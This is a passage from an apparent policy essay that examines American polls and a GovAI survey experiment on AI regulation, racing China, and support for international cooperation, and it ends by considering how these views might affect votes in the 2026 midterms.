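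Older voters' answers suggest that naming China changes people's priorities. In May 2026, Fox News asked voters whether regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first. Among those aged 65 and over, 88% chose protection, compared with 66% of those under 30. The following month, the AI Policy Institute also found that the oldest voters were the keenest on safety review. But in Fox's December 2025 poll, where staying ahead of countries like China was given as the reason for speed, voters over 65 were less likely than those under 30 to favour a slower pace.

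Older people also care much more about the lead. Pew found that 56% of those aged 65 and over called it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. It makes sense that they would put protecting the public ahead of innovation but hesitate when the rival is China. The three polls used different samples, so this is only a hint that the answers depended on which downside the question named.

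### A reminder about China

In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, support for limiting AI development fell when respondents considered competition from China, but limits remained the more popular choice. The group sorts voters into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority", which suggests that it leans right. At first, 66% of Americans preferred policies that limited rapid AI development in the United States, with almost no difference between the parties, and 19% preferred policies that allowed it. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50% still wanted limits and 33% wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible, so the lead for limits fell from 47 points to 17.

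That is a large shift, but the pollsters had no control group. They asked everyone the same question before and after reminding them about China, and some people may have changed their answers because they took the repetition as a hint that they should. Others may have kept their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide some of the effect. The pollsters could have dealt with this by reminding only half of the sample about China.

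The group's summary includes a section on how to use the data, which advises readers that the threat of China leading can "soften support" for restrictions on AI. It refers to the Biden administration's 2022 plan for an AI bill of rights and warns that such limits may let China lead. Rapid development still remained a minority position, as the summary acknowledges, even though the group wanted to weaken support for limits and asked about China just before repeating the question.

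Fewer than half of respondents (43%) agreed that the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development at home. Among Republicans, 47% agreed, compared with 37% of Democrats. Many people in both parties therefore did not accept the argument for racing China, even before anyone made the case for cooperation.

Trust in an agreement was much lower, with 74% saying they did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international agreements to limit AI. That included 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Only 4% trusted it a great deal. Campaigners for joint limits have to address this distrust in both parties.

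At least 24% of respondents distrusted China but still wanted limits at home, since 74% expressed distrust and 50% still wanted limits at the end. These people could support safety rules for American companies and still reject a treaty that relied on China to keep its promises. Inspections might change some of their minds, but none of the poll's options included them.

Later polls also suggest that voters support domestic AI rules more readily than cooperation with other governments. In the Fox poll of May 2026, 80% put protecting the public ahead of innovation, but only 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while 49% preferred to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans favoured independence. The AI Policy Institute found that 78% preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation, but only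 55% favoured coordinating on standards with allies. Voters who hesitate to coordinate with allies will probably be even warier of coordinating with China.

A week earlier, 77% of Republicans had supported Trump negotiating with China. They may have seen no conflict between that and acting independently, because the question described Trump forcing American rules on Beijing.

Question wording also matters for Democrats. When Gallup asked how the United States should develop AI, 58% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans wanted to work with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries. Democrats who gave that answer might see the coalition as a way to compete with China, so it does not necessarily show support for a deal with Beijing.

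### Does the shared-threat message change minds?

Most polls show only what people already think or how they respond to a statement they are given. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. But respondents had to accept or reject both parts together, and it is easy to agree that Congress should address a serious risk. To learn whether a message persuades people, researchers have to show it to a randomly chosen group and compare that group's answers with everyone else's.

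Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance group then based at Oxford University, ran such an experiment on 2,000 American adults in 2018. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes how they told everyone that an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. Some respondents then read one of three short news articles:

- a national security official's argument that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China;
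- a warning from Elon Musk that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war;
- the same warning about war, with an appeal from Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then rated their agreement with two statements. One favoured investing more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and the other favoured working hard to cooperate with China "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". Musk's warning reduced agreement with the military investment by 27%. The other two articles had little effect on agreement with either statement, and none of the three clearly increased support for cooperation. On average, people weakly agreed with both statements, whatever they had read. Answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so many people saw no conflict between arming against China and cooperating with it.

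The experiment was well designed. GovAI (2019) registered its analysis in advance, which prevented the researchers from searching the data for a favorable result, and assigned people to four groups with equal probability. But each group, including the one that read no article, had only about 500 people. For a yes-or-no question, the difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the researchers could easily have missed a small effect.

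Both sides have some reason to be disappointed by these results. The official's argument didn't increase support for military spending, which people who spread the race message would have expected it to do. The warning of catastrophe at most made people less keen on an arms build-up. It didn't make them want to work with China, which is what advocates of cooperation would have hoped for. The appeal to common humanity had no measurable effect, which suggests that slogans like Altman's "Team Humanity" may not persuade voters.

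It is unclear why Musk's article worked better than Hawking's, since both warned of the same war. People may have found Musk more believable, or the appeal to humanity in Hawking's article may have distracted them from the danger. The difference could also be due to chance, because the researchers tested several effects at once. Musk has since become closely tied to Republican politics, so the same article might now persuade different people.

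The experiment also tested only part of the shared-threat message, because its articles were about a war between the two countries and did not mention AI escaping control or terrorists using it to make weapons. The respondents had not yet used ChatGPT or heard of AI agents breaking into companies. A new experiment might find larger effects because the danger is now easier to imagine, or smaller ones because many people have already made up their minds.

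There is some evidence for the second possibility. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans already agreed that losing control of AI was a serious risk that Congress should deal with. Advocates have little room to raise those numbers, and another warning about rogue AI would mostly repeat what people already say they believe. Voters' doubts are about China, particularly whether it would keep its word. Explaining how inspections work might therefore build more support for cooperation than warning about extinction, though the GovAI researchers did not test a message about inspections.

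Advocates also have to decide which danger to emphasise. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it. Misuse is the more common fear, but it is also easier to blame on China.

### From answers to votes

Even voters who have been won over may not vote differently. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 23% trusted the Democratic Party more on the issue, while 21% trusted the Republican Party more and 39% said that neither could do a good job. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans had a small edge on AI in a New York Times/Siena poll earlier that month. People who want safety rules therefore had no obvious party to vote for.

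The Human Artistry Campaign calls AI guardrails a "vote-moving issue", but its opinion survey didn't record how people voted. Claims Journal reports that many candidates from both parties did run against the expansion of AI in the 2026 midterms, but it connects this to electricity prices, new data centres and fear of job losses. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was self-driving trucks taking his work. If Theusch voted for a critic of AI, we could infer little from his vote about his views on losing control of superintelligence, and nothing about his views on China.

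Republican losses in November are similarly hard to interpret. Voters had many reasons besides AI to punish the president's party, and where both candidates had criticised AI companies, the issue gave voters no reason to prefer either one. An agreement with China would be more likely to divide candidates, because one could defend it as protection from a common danger while the other attacked it as a surrender of the American lead.

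In a campaign like that, voters would hear about China's progress for months instead of in a single survey question. The New Majority Project's poll suggests that such reminders could turn some supporters of limits against them, and its figures on trust suggest that Republicans would be more receptive. Supporters of the agreement would advertise too, and could probably appeal to the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll who worry about human survival. A Republican senator in a safe seat might worry more about a primary challenger than about either group, since primary voters are mostly Republicans, who care more than other voters about staying ahead.
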